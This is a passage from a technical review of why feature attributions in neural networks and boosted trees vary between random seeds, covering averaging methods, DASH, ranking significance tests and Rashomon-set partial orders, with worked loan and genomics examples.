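Other proposals try to make the methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the data into regions where interactions and correlations between features matter less, so that different methods give similar results within each region. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a framework called PEAR trains a network so that its explainers reach a consensus. However, methods can agree with each other while their attributions still vary between seeds. The three methods already agree perfectly on instances A and B, so a penalty on their disagreement would not change either network.

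### When do votes between methods help?

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested whether combining methods finds the important parts of an image better than the best single method. They used ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet photographs and three sets of medical images. They ranked patches of 14 × 14 pixels with ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP.

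The researchers combined the rankings by simple averaging and by four voting rules. The Borda count, for example, gives each patch points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. The theory behind such rules makes two assumptions:

- The rankings are independent of each other.
- Rankings become exponentially rarer the further they are from the true one. For a ranking π and the true ranking π*, the probability is proportional to exp(−γ · d(π, π*)), where d is the distance between the two rankings and γ sets how quickly the probability falls.

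Explanations of a single network clearly violate the independence assumption. To see how much this matters, Xu and colleagues trained separate networks on non-overlapping parts of the data and combined their explanations. The results were about as good as when all the networks trained on the same data.

The assumption about distances mattered more. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the researchers substituted the combined ranking and checked whether the distances from it followed an exponential distribution. They kept only the smallest group of top methods that passed. The table gives ResNet-18's performance after they hid the 20 highest-ranked patches. Lower is better, because hiding important patches should reduce its performance more.

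| Combination | ImageNet, all methods | ImageNet, selected methods | Skin images, all methods | Skin images, selected methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

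Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets, and voting between all ten methods helped only slightly or not at all. Voting between selected methods did best. Xu and colleagues call this a clear improvement, but the result depends on the measure. On a related score based on changes in the network's predictions, where lower is again better, the best single method still did better on ImageNet (0.34, against 0.37 to 0.43 for the selected combinations). The selection also cannot detect a mistake that the methods share, because it compares them only with their own combined ranking.

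The study is about the choice of explanation method, not the seed. It included retrained networks, but measured how well their combined explanations found important patches. A test of seed instability would compare one network's combined ranking with another's.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad averages attributions over noisy copies of an input, which removes much of their fine variation around that input and could also reduce seed instability. Adding noise η to the input changes the first layer's computation from Wx + b to Wx + b + Wη, so it acts like random noise in that layer's biases. Ley and colleagues found that this kind of noise made instances agree more.

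However, smoothing cannot remove a lasting preference for one feature, and it leaves the gradient of instance A at (1.5, 0.5). Evidence from retrained image networks is mixed. Woerl and colleagues found that applying SmoothGrad to integrated gradients raised the highest signal-to-noise ratio but lowered the lowest.

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) replaces the plain average with an average of scores near the median. Its method, MeTFA, explains several noisy copies of an input and sorts the scores for each feature. Each score has a 50% chance of lying above the median, so the binomial distribution gives a confidence interval for the median without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. MeTFA averages only the scores inside this interval. With ten copies and 95% confidence, it keeps the second- to eighth-smallest scores, so a single extreme value has little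 effect.

The variance of the result shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of copies. In a test with DenseNet169 and RISE, an explainer that covers random parts of the image, MeTFA reduced the standard deviation of the scores under input noise from 0.116 to about 0.05. Most of this kind of gain comes from averaging itself. On the gradients of a ResNet50, MeTFA's standard deviation was only 2% to 11% lower than SmoothGrad's.

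MeTFA can also test whether a feature's score is significantly above a threshold. With ten copies, at least nine scores have to exceed it. The result holds for one network only. Suppose an analyst rescales the scores of the duplicated dataset to (0.75, 0.25) for instance A and (0.25, 0.75) for instance B, and sets the threshold at 0.5. In instance A, all ten scores of x₁ exceed the threshold, so x₁ is significantly important with a p-value of 0.001. In instance B, x₁ is significantly unimportant with the same p-value.

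Gan and colleagues tested fixed, trained networks, so their experiments cover noise in the input and the explainer but not variation from the random seed. The same test would cover seed variation if the ten scores came from ten independently trained networks.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculate how many altered copies of an input such an average needs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back through the network, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs. If a score always lies in a range of width w, the average of m copies is within t of its long-run value with probability 1 − δ as soon as

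m = w² · ln(2/δ)/(2t²)

The bound on w depends on the size of the network's weights for gradients, but not for LRP-β, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. With β = 0, which passes on only positive contributions, w is 1, so 185 copies guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. This is a weak guarantee for an image, because the scores of all its pixels add up to at most 1. With β = 1 and ten layers, the bound on w rises to about 790,000, which is too large to be useful in practice.

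The researchers also compared averages over separate sets of 25 to 100 altered copies, using three pretrained image networks. The differences were at least 50 times larger for gradients than for LRP-β, but much of this gap came from the larger numbers in gradient maps. After the researchers scaled all maps to the same length, the differences for squared gradients were two to five times those for LRP-β with β = 0, and 0.9 to 2.2 times those with β = 1.

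The analysis shows how quickly the average settles for one network. Two networks trained from different seeds could each settle quickly on a different map, and Binder and colleagues did not compare retrained networks. They use their result to explain why LRP maps change little when random weights replace a network's trained ones. Such a method might also give similar maps across seeds, but partly because its maps depend little on what the networks have learned.

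### Changing how integrated gradients divides the credit

Myana and colleagues redesigned integrated gradients so that sudden jumps in the gradient have less influence. Their method follows the path from the baseline to the input and divides each small change in the output, df, among the features:

scoreᵢ = ∫ wᵢ df, with wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point on the path. The method gives most of the credit to the features with the largest gradients when the temperature τ is low, and divides it almost equally among all features when τ is high. Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3.

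For instance A, the squared gradients are 2.25 and 0.25 along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output rises by 2. The share of x₁ is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−2/τ)).

| Method | Instance A | Instance B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 1.50) |
| τ = 1 | (1.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 1.76) |
| τ = 3 | (1.32, 0.68) | (0.68, 1.32) |
| τ = 100 | (1.01, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.01) |

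With a low temperature, the two instances' attributions differ more than they do with ordinary integrated gradients. A high temperature brings the scores closer together, but the ranking still flips between them. It also does this when one feature is unused. For the model f = 2x₁, which ignores x₂, the scores are (1.02, 0.98) with τ = 100. Even with τ = 3, they are (1.58, 0.42), so the unused feature gets 21% of the total attribution. The weights are also never negative, so every feature gets the same sign at each step, and the method cannot show that one feature raises the output while another lowers it.

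In tests on eleven image networks, the method was on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the input than the next best method. It was about as good at ranking pixels by importance and took little extra computation. Part of the gain in stability probably comes from dividing credit evenly. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.1, its weight with τ = 3 is only 0.3% larger than that of a pixel with no influence at all, so the map can change only slightly.

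The size of the gain also depends on the measure. On ResNet101, the largest change in the map was almost 8,000 times smaller than for integrated gradients, but only 28 times smaller when divided by the size of the map. These tests used one trained copy of each network, so they measure stability to input changes, not across different seeds.

### Averaging over different architectures

Averaging explanations over several models does reduce the effect of the seed, since each model comes from its own training run. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, computed LIME or SmoothGrad maps of the same images for 81 publicly available ImageNet networks. They did the same for 85 networks they fine-tuned to recognise bird species. For each image, they rescaled the networks' maps and averaged them into a consensus. Each network's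 consensus score is the similarity between its maps and this average.

A network's consensus score correlated with its accuracy, at 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.91 on the bird images when using LIME, and at 0.78 and 0.88 when using SmoothGrad. The score also correlated with how well the network's maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the birds (0.89 for LIME and 0.91 for SmoothGrad). The consensus itself matched these outlines better than any single network did, and a consensus of about 15 randomly chosen networks matched them nearly as well as one of all 85.

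These correlations span networks from the old and fairly inaccurate AlexNet to much more accurate ones, so they do not show that the score could identify the better of two equally accurate instances of one architecture. Li, Xiong and colleagues did not train any architecture repeatedly from different seeds, so their study cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the architecture. The outlines are a useful check only when networks ought to rely on the object itself. The researchers point out that every image in their main datasets shows one main object, and that the consensus may not match the outlines in more complicated scenes.

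This kind of consensus describes what many networks have in common, so it is more useful to a scientist than to a loan applicant. With LIME, it doesn't show whether a region counts for or against the class, because the researchers square the scores before averaging them. The consensus also depends on which models are included. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that their attributions still differ with the type of model. Averaging over mostly convolutional networks could therefore give a different consensus from averaging over mostly transformers, however many seeds each group includes.

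Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average the attributions of even more dissimilar models: a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. If one model predicts the opposite class, they first reverse the signs of its scores so that all three explanations refer to the same outcome. They tested how much the average changes when the input changes slightly, without retraining the models. Before averaging, they also removed highly correlated features from the data, which eliminates one of the main causes of seed instability.

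## What is given up when attributions are made stable?

Averaging attributions over seeds or architectures makes them steadier than one network's scores because it leaves out what is particular to each network. Some of this loss is unavoidable when equally good models disagree, as Caraker and colleagues prove for feature rankings. It matters most to people who want to know how one deployed network works. Stability also does not guarantee that the scores are right.

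### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

Caraker and colleagues define three properties that a user might want from a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, it places one above the other.

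Their theorem states that if two equally good models, f and f′, score features j and k in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose f scores j higher and f′ scores k higher. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, the same order applies to f′, but then it is not faithful to f′, which scores k higher. Placing k above j makes the ranking unfaithful to f in the same way. In the dataset with two identical inputs, instances A and B are such a pair of models.

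Giving up completeness is not enough to keep the other two properties under this strict definition of faithfulness, although the theorem seems to let users keep any two of the three. Being faithful to f requires ranking j above k, and being faithful to f′ requires ranking k above j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both, even if it is incomplete. A tie also fails, because it places neither feature above the other. Ties help only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning when they evaluate ties, and count a tie as no error.

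With two interchangeable features, each order occurs in half of the models, so any fixed order is wrong for half of them. With five, there are 120 equally likely orders, so a fixed ranking matches one model in 120.

### Which results apply to neural networks?

The proof requires only that two models disagree, so it covers neural networks as well as trees. Such disagreement is always possible when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither.

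Caraker and colleagues measured how often models disagree in practice, which the theorem does not show, by training 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the share was 93%. They call these figures conservative, because a sample of 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But a dataset with many correlated pairs is also more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding it, so with 20 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would exceed it 79% of the time.

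It is also unclear how much two features' true effects must differ before their order becomes stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, features with true effects of 1.1 and 0.9 swapped ranks 48% of the time. In a finer simulation that Caraker and colleagues describe as an extension of the first, the order never changed with the same correlation and effects.

Caraker and colleagues' more precise results depend on assumptions about boosted trees, which are built one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that the feature chosen first keeps an advantage. For two features with correlation ρ, the first then gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the second. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was 2.0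 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. Caraker and colleagues have no such formula for neural networks.

### Averaging and accepting ties

DASH, an averaging method by Caraker and colleagues, trains M models independently and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them. Interchangeable features have the same average over all seeds, so their scores approach the same value as M grows, whatever the type of model. The method is meant to report such features as tied.

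The proof that interchangeable features tie exactly in a finite ensemble assumes boosted trees and a balanced ensemble, in which each of these features comes first in the same number of models. An ensemble of 25, the size that Caraker and colleagues recommend, cannot be balanced for two features because 25 is odd. With 24 models, a perfect balance occurs by chance only 16% of the time. In their comparison with other methods, the DASH averages left none of the 40 pairs of correlated features tied. Averaging alone therefore does not decide which features are tied, and someone has to choose how small a difference counts as a tie, usually with a statistical test.

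Caraker and colleagues also prove that DASH is the best method among those that tie interchangeable features and do not systematically shift the scores. The variance part of the proof assumes normally distributed scores. If the scores had heavier tails, another average could do better. With a Laplace distribution, for example, the median would need only half as many models as the mean. Their claim that every method is either faithful and unstable or stable with ties leaves out methods that report intervals or probabilities. A statement such as "income ranks first in 55% of instances" is stable and accurate, and it requires neither a fixed order nor a tie.

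A companion paper suggests that the averaging matters more than the rest of the method. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe a longer version of DASH:

1. Train 200 boosted tree models with random settings, allowing each tree to use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose predictions are nearly as good as those of the best one.
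3. From these, choose up to 30 that rely on different features.
4. Average their SHAP values.

They compared this with simply retraining from different seeds and averaging. The table shows how consistent the rankings were over repeated runs.

| Method | Artificial data, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| One very large model | 0.938 | – |
| Best single model | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Retraining and averaging | about 0.98 | 0.862 |
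| DASH | about 0.98 | 0.925 |

On the artificial data, plain retraining did as well as DASH. On the breast cancer data it achieved almost 90% of DASH's improvement over the best single model. The very large model had about 15,000 trees, as many as all the DASH models together, but gave the least consistent rankings. The researchers think this is because the feature chosen first gains an advantage that grows as more trees build on that choice. Independent models make the choice separately, so averaging them can cancel the advantage.

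The companion paper also measures "accuracy" on artificial data as agreement with an equal split that the researchers chose in advance. The longer version of DASH encourages an equal split by hiding most features from each tree. Its average also describes deliberately varied models, which may differ from those that a lender's usual training procedure produces.

### Explaining models that nobody uses

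Caraker and colleagues count it as an advantage that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. But the explanation can then describe something other than the model that makes the decisions. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and a lender deploys a network with weights (2, 0) on them, which ignores the debt ratio. Other seeds give (0, 2), and the average is (1, 1). Caraker and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants that the two features are "jointly the primary risk factors". An applicant who then pays off debt without earning more will get the same score.

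Making attributions stable discards the order within a group of interchangeable features. Retraining would change that order, so it is worthless to someone studying the data, but it shows the applicant what the deployed network responded to.

The size of the mismatch follows from the earlier averaging formula. If two instances agree to the degree r, one instance agrees with the average of M others to the degree

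r / √( r + (1 − r)/M )

As M grows, this approaches √r, not 1. The table applies the formula to the image classifiers of Woerl and colleagues, using the same three signal-to-noise ratios as before.

| Method | Two single networks | Two ensembles of 30 | One network and an ensemble of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (ratio 0.42) | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Gradient (ratio 0.59) | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| LIME (ratio 1.00) | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

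Two teams that each average the gradients of 30 networks would get very similar maps. But if either team deployed a single network, the similarity between the average and that network's own gradient would be only 0.49. Averaging more networks would raise this to 0.51 at most.

One way to avoid the mismatch is to deploy the ensemble. Under the conditions explained earlier, the average of the members' input gradients, integrated gradients or signed SHAP values then explains the deployed model exactly, but an average of absolute SHAP values does not. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than a single network, though sometimes only slightly, but the lender has to run every member for each decision. A distilled student needs less computation and has exact attributions of its own, although these can still depend on the student's seed.

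The alternative is to keep the single network and state that the average describes networks trained in this way on these data, rather than that particular network. In the example, it is true that such networks rely about equally on income and debt ratio. This is enough for a researcher, but to answer an applicant the lender also needs the deployed network's own attribution. Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend that someone debugging a deployed model be shown its SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability.

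A description of the training procedure also does not necessarily describe the data. When two inputs are identical, the data cannot determine how to split the credit between them.

### Averages can be harder to read

The attributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each a simple description of a model that uses one feature. Their average, (1, 1), describes neither model, but it is correct for the averaged model, which uses both features. A reader could wrongly take it to mean that every network uses both.

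Averaged attributions also tend to include more features. Suppose 50 features carry similar information and each network relies on five of them, chosen at random. An average over M networks then includes about 50 × (1 − 0.9^M) features, which is 33 for ten networks and 48 for 30. Keeping only the top five would bring back the instability, because the features' average attributions are all close together.

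Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, use a measure of complexity that makes this loss of simplicity easy to calculate. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total absolute score, the complexity is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Complexity is zero when one feature has all the credit and highest when all features share it equally. When no scores are negative and all members have the same total, averaging cannot reduce complexity below the members' average. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a complexity of 0, but their average, (1, 1), has 0.69. With mixed signs, averaging can reduce it. For example, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a complexity of 0.64, but their average, (1, 0), has 0. Averaging therefore simplifies explanations when it cancels noise and complicates them when it combines different rationales.

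Shaikhina and colleagues trained neural networks and boosted trees on income, criminal justice and breast cancer data, varying the starting point and the training examples. They computed quality scores for each model's explanations and averaged the scores over the models. They then compared these averages between two groups of inputs, those on which the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly and the rest. They therefore did not measure whether an ensemble's explanation is more complex or less faithful than a single model's.

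On the income data, the complexity of exact Shapley values was 1.96 for the uncertain inputs and 1.88 for the others. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to credit spread evenly over 7.1 and 6.6 features. Faithfulness was measured as the correlation between the features' scores and the change in the prediction when each feature was hidden. This correlation averaged within 0.02 of zero for every explanation method and both groups of inputs, so it hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

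The variance of the Shapley values was more than five times as high for the uncertain inputs, but Brunet and colleagues found almost no connection between uncertain predictions and unstable explanations on two of their three datasets. The two results are compatible. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so when predictions vary between models, the scores usually vary too. Brunet and colleagues measured whether the same features stayed in the top five, which they can do even when all the scores grow or shrink.

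### Are stable attributions more accurate?

Checking whether an attribution finds the right features requires knowing which features matter. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, added features with known effects to real data. They trained networks to predict the height of about 300,000 people from more than half a million genetic variants, and measured three things:

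- **Recall:** They added 400 artificial variants related to height and counted how many ranked in the top 1%.
- **Precision:** They gave the network an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling real variants between people. The more decoys reached the top 1%, the lower the precision.
- **Variability:** They trained ten networks with different starting weights and data orders. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score by its mean, and then took the median over all variants.

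The experiments tested four attribution methods with and without SmoothGrad. The table omits Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT because their results were almost the same as those of integrated gradients.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Input gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
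| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The plain input gradient was the most stable method and among the most precise, while the least stable method was also the least accurate. But stability and accuracy did not always change together. SmoothGrad made the input gradient slightly less stable without affecting its accuracy. With integrated gradients, SmoothGrad raised recall by half but reduced variability by only 6%.

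Much of this gain in recall may come from including people whom integrated gradients otherwise ignores, rather than from removing noise. Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between a person's genotype and a baseline, which here was the most common genotype, so people with that genotype add nothing to a variant's score. SmoothGrad's noise moves their genotypes away from the baseline, so they contribute too. The input gradient is not multiplied by this difference, which would explain why its recall did not improve.

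The recall and precision figures each come from one separately trained network, not from the ten used to measure variability. The benchmark therefore does not show whether the variants with stable scores were the right ones, or whether averaging the ten networks would have found more of the right ones. The median variability also mostly reflects variants that matter little, since these are probably the great majority.

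Reynolds and Pan's comparison with a standard genetic analysis shows that a result can be independent of the seed and still miss important features. The standard analysis fits a separate linear regression to each variant, with no random starting weights, so repeating it on the same data gives identical scores. It found all the artificial variants with additive effects and 83% of those with dominant effects, where one copy is enough, but none of those that require two copies or act only in combination with another variant. The networks found about 20% of the variants that act in combination. Overall, the linear analysis still had a higher recall than integrated gradients without smoothing (46% against 40%).

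### Stability that does not come from the network

A study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, illustrates how hard it can be to interpret high stability. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten highly accurate networks for each of nine diagnoses, using about 870,000 recordings. For 12 attribution methods, they measured the correlation between the maps of networks that started from different random weights. SmoothGrad had the highest correlation, at 0.82, and Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with a modified gradient, had the lowest, at 0.29. Most methods were between 0.41 and 0.65.

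On photographs, by contrast, SmoothGrad on integrated gradients was fairly unstable and GradCAM was the most stable method. In the heart study, the agreement between GradCAM maps varied more than it did for any other method. A method's stability on one kind of data therefore does not reliably predict its stability on another.

Arends and colleagues then tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced one trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Most methods' maps soon had almost no correlation with the originals. The maps from SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even after all the weights were random. Some of SmoothGrad's agreement between seeds may therefore come from the recording or the architecture rather than the training.

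Another test favoured SmoothGrad. The researchers took the 30% of each recording that a method scored highest and replaced it with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus some noise. With SmoothGrad, the network's score for separating patients with and without the diagnosis fell to 0.50, which is chance level (1 is perfect). With most other methods it fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, and with GradCAM only to 0.92. Interpolation can restore an isolated point almost perfectly but not a long stretch, so the test probably favours maps that highlight connected areas. This cannot fully explain the result, because GradCAM also highlights broad areas and did worst.

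In the extreme case, a method that ignored the network and highlighted the tallest peak in every heartbeat would be perfectly stable, because retraining would never change its output, but it would explain nothing about the network.

Real methods can have this problem in part. Suppose a share s of the variation in a map depends only on the input, and the rest depends on the network's weights. If the second part agrees between seeds to the degree r, the whole map agrees to the degree

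s + (1 − s)r

With r = 0.3 and s = 0.5, agreement between seeds rises from 0.30 to 0.65, although the map now contains less information about the network. The correlation between a trained network's map and a randomised network's map estimates s, provided that the parts of the two maps that depend on the weights are unrelated. Subtracting s from the agreement and dividing by 1 − s then gives r. For SmoothGrad's agreement of 0.82, a correlation of 0.2 between the trained and randomised networks' maps would give r = 0.78, while 0.6 would give only 0.55.

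## How should the disagreement that remains be reported?

When equally good instances still disagree, a single ranked list hides this. A lender or scientist can instead report how much each score varies, leave some features unordered, or give one total for features that carry similar information. The table shows invented scores from five instances of a network for one rejected loan applicant. A positive score means that the feature raised the predicted risk. Income and debt ratio are strongly correlated in the training data.

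| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Debt ratio | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Savings | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Years in job | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

A ranking by the mean puts income first, although two of the five instances give debt ratio the higher score.

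### Intervals for each score

With five instances, the 95% confidence interval for a feature's average score is the mean ± 2.78 × s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the feature's scores across the instances. For income, s is 0.091 and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.47. For age, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, so we cannot tell from these instances whether age raises or lowers the risk.

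This interval is for the average score over all seeds, and it narrows as the lender trains more instances. The score from a single new instance can fall well outside it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the range for one further instance is the mean ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), which for income is 0.08 to 0.64.

Separate intervals don't reliably show which of two features ranks higher, because they leave out the correlation between the features' scores. In the table, debt ratio tends to score low when income scores high, so the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.029, about twice what it would be if the two scores varied independently.

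Caraker and colleagues tested a method that leaves two features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. On artificial data it ranked about 22 of 40 correlated pairs. The order within those ranked pairs flipped in 0.2% of comparisons at a correlation of 0.5 and in 3.1% at 0.9. The averages over 25 models discussed earlier flipped more often, but they ranked all 40 pairs, including the hardest ones.

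### The pairwise test

Caraker and colleagues recommend testing the difference between two features directly:

1. Find the pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5.
2. Train five models from different seeds and compute the scores in each.
3. For each pair, subtract one feature's score from the other's in every model.
4. Divide the absolute value of the mean difference by its standard error, s/√M, where s is now the standard deviation of the differences and M the number of models. Call the result Z.
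5. If Z is below 1.96, leave the order open or average over at least 25 models.

For boosted trees, they first run a quicker screen on one model, comparing how often its trees split on each feature. Neural networks have no splits to count, so their users have to start with several trained networks.

In the table, income minus debt ratio is 0.22, −0.12, 0.12, −0.18 and 0.11. The mean is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.077, so Z is 0.39 and the test can't determine which of the two features ranks higher. For savings minus years in job, the mean is 0.06 and the standard error is 0.018, so Z is 3.4 and the test ranks savings higher.

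Caraker and colleagues apply the test to scores averaged over a dataset. They argue that the order of two features for one person is, on average, at least as unstable as their order over the whole dataset. A lender explaining the decision on one applicant should therefore test that applicant's scores.

On German Credit, with a lower correlation threshold of 0.3, the workflow picked out an applicant's job type and whether they had a telephone. Z was 0.64 over five models, and the flip rate was 40%. A report would show these two features as tied. The tie means only that their order is unresolved after five models, which can be too few to detect a real difference. Caraker and colleagues calculate that a two-thirds chance of detecting a gap Δ requires about 5.7 × σ²/Δ² models, so five are enough only if Δ is at least slightly larger than the spread σ. They describe the five-model test as a fast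 screen, not a certificate of stability.

### What a significant result does not guarantee

The threshold of 1.96 suits large samples. With five models, the standard error is a rough estimate, so two features with equal average scores exceed the threshold about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) uses a paired t-test, which corrects for this by raising the threshold to 2.78 for five models.

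The average order can also be significant when many individual models have the opposite order, because training more models makes the average more certain without making the models agree. Caraker and colleagues state that at most about 2.5% of models have the less common order when Z is at least 1.96. But their own formula for this share, Φ(−Z/√M), where M is the number of models, gives 19% for Z = 1.96 with five models, 35% with 25 and 42% with 100.

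In their breast cancer results, about 170 pairs were unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models had the less common order. The test left 47 pairs open, all of them unstable, so more than 120 unstable pairs passed it. A report on the example should therefore say that savings ranks above years in job on average, and that one of the five instances reversed them.

Z is still useful for sorting pairs from more to less stable. Its correlation with the flip rate was −0.89 for boosted trees on the breast cancer data and −0.87 for neural networks. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities are calculated from the same scores, and random numbers alone gave a correlation of −0.56.

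### Many comparisons at once

Five features form 10 pairs, and 30 features form 435. If all 435 pairs were tied on average, testing each at a 5% error rate would still rank one feature above the other in about 22 of them. Neuhof and Benjamini correct for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

In the example, the p-value for the difference between savings and years in job is 0.027. Eight of the other nine pairs have smaller p-values, so Holm's method doubles it to 0.054, which is above 0.05 and leaves the order of the two features unresolved. Neuhof and Benjamini use the remaining significant differences to give each feature a range of possible ranks. Here income and debt ratio share ranks 1 to 2, savings and years in job share ranks 3 to 4, and age is fifth. The method aims for 95% confidence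 that all the ranges are correct simultaneously.

Their own experiments concern a different source of uncertainty, the choice of examples to explain with one fixed model. In a model of bicycle rentals, for instance, the ranks of month and working day depended on which 50 observations they explained. The calculation accounts for uncertainty from the random seed only if each set of scores comes from a separately trained instance of the model.

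Correcting for comparisons between every pair of features makes real differences harder to detect. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid much of this problem by testing only whether the top few features belong at the top. They designed their tests for sampling noise in SHAP and LIME and assume that the features' scores are independent. Across seeds, the scores can be strongly dependent, as those for income and debt ratio are in the table.

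Goldwasser and Hooker also warn against adding runs until a result becomes significant, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and increasing to 10 or 25 for pairs that remain unclear. This procedure carries the same risk, and they acknowledge that it needs stricter thresholds.

### Keeping only what every good model agrees on

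Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply a stricter rule:

1. Choose the highest acceptable loss, ε, for models in the Rashomon set.
2. Remove every feature whose score is positive in some of these models and negative in others.
3. Rank one feature above another only if its score is at least as large in every model, ignoring the sign.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave pairs of features unordered. If the five instances in the table were the whole set, age would drop out of the ranking. Income and debt ratio would both rank above savings and years in job, with no order within either pair.

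Laberge and colleagues illustrate the idea with five small neural networks trained on artificial data, in which two features, x₁ and x₂, play identical roles. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and so did the average. The fifth network, which was the second most accurate, ranked x₁ higher. The partial order correctly left the two unordered. It still placed both above a third feature and removed a fourth, which had no effect on the outcome.

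Requiring all models to agree keeps the reported statements consistent with each other. Suppose 90% of models rank A above B and 90% rank B above C. As few as 80% may rank A above C, so a report with a 90% threshold could include the first two statements and omit the third. However, requiring full agreement means that one model in 1,000 with a different ranking can remove a statement. Laberge and colleagues reply that this model also fits the data acceptably, so its different ranking is a reason to doubt the statement.

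### How the tolerated loss changes the report

A higher ε admits more models, so fewer statements survive. For a linear model with squared error, the possible range of the difference between two scores grows with the square root of the extra loss. Take two features with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 and best weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the scores are equal to the weights, and their difference is

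0.2 ± √(20 × extra loss)

If we allow an extra loss of 0.001, the difference lies between 0.06 and 0.34, so every model ranks x₁ higher. If we allow 0.003, it lies between −0.04 and 0.44, so models can disagree on the order. If the features were uncorrelated, every model would rank x₁ higher up to an extra loss of 0.02.

Laberge and colleagues plot the number of surviving statements against ε and choose a value by eye. For house prices, they accepted $200 of extra error, a small amount for houses worth $50,000 to $500,000. That error is an average over many houses, so predictions for a single house can still vary widely. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, they ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. The best-fitting model gave that house's lack of a garage a clearly negative score, but other models in the set gave it a positive score, so the feature dropped out of the explanation. Overall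 quality and first-floor area stayed at the top.

Laberge and colleagues also fitted models to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and compared a young Black defendant with an older white one. The best model attributed part of the difference in risk to race. Some models with 2% more loss gave race the opposite sign, while age remained the main factor in all of them. They caution that their models use seven features and only imitate COMPAS.

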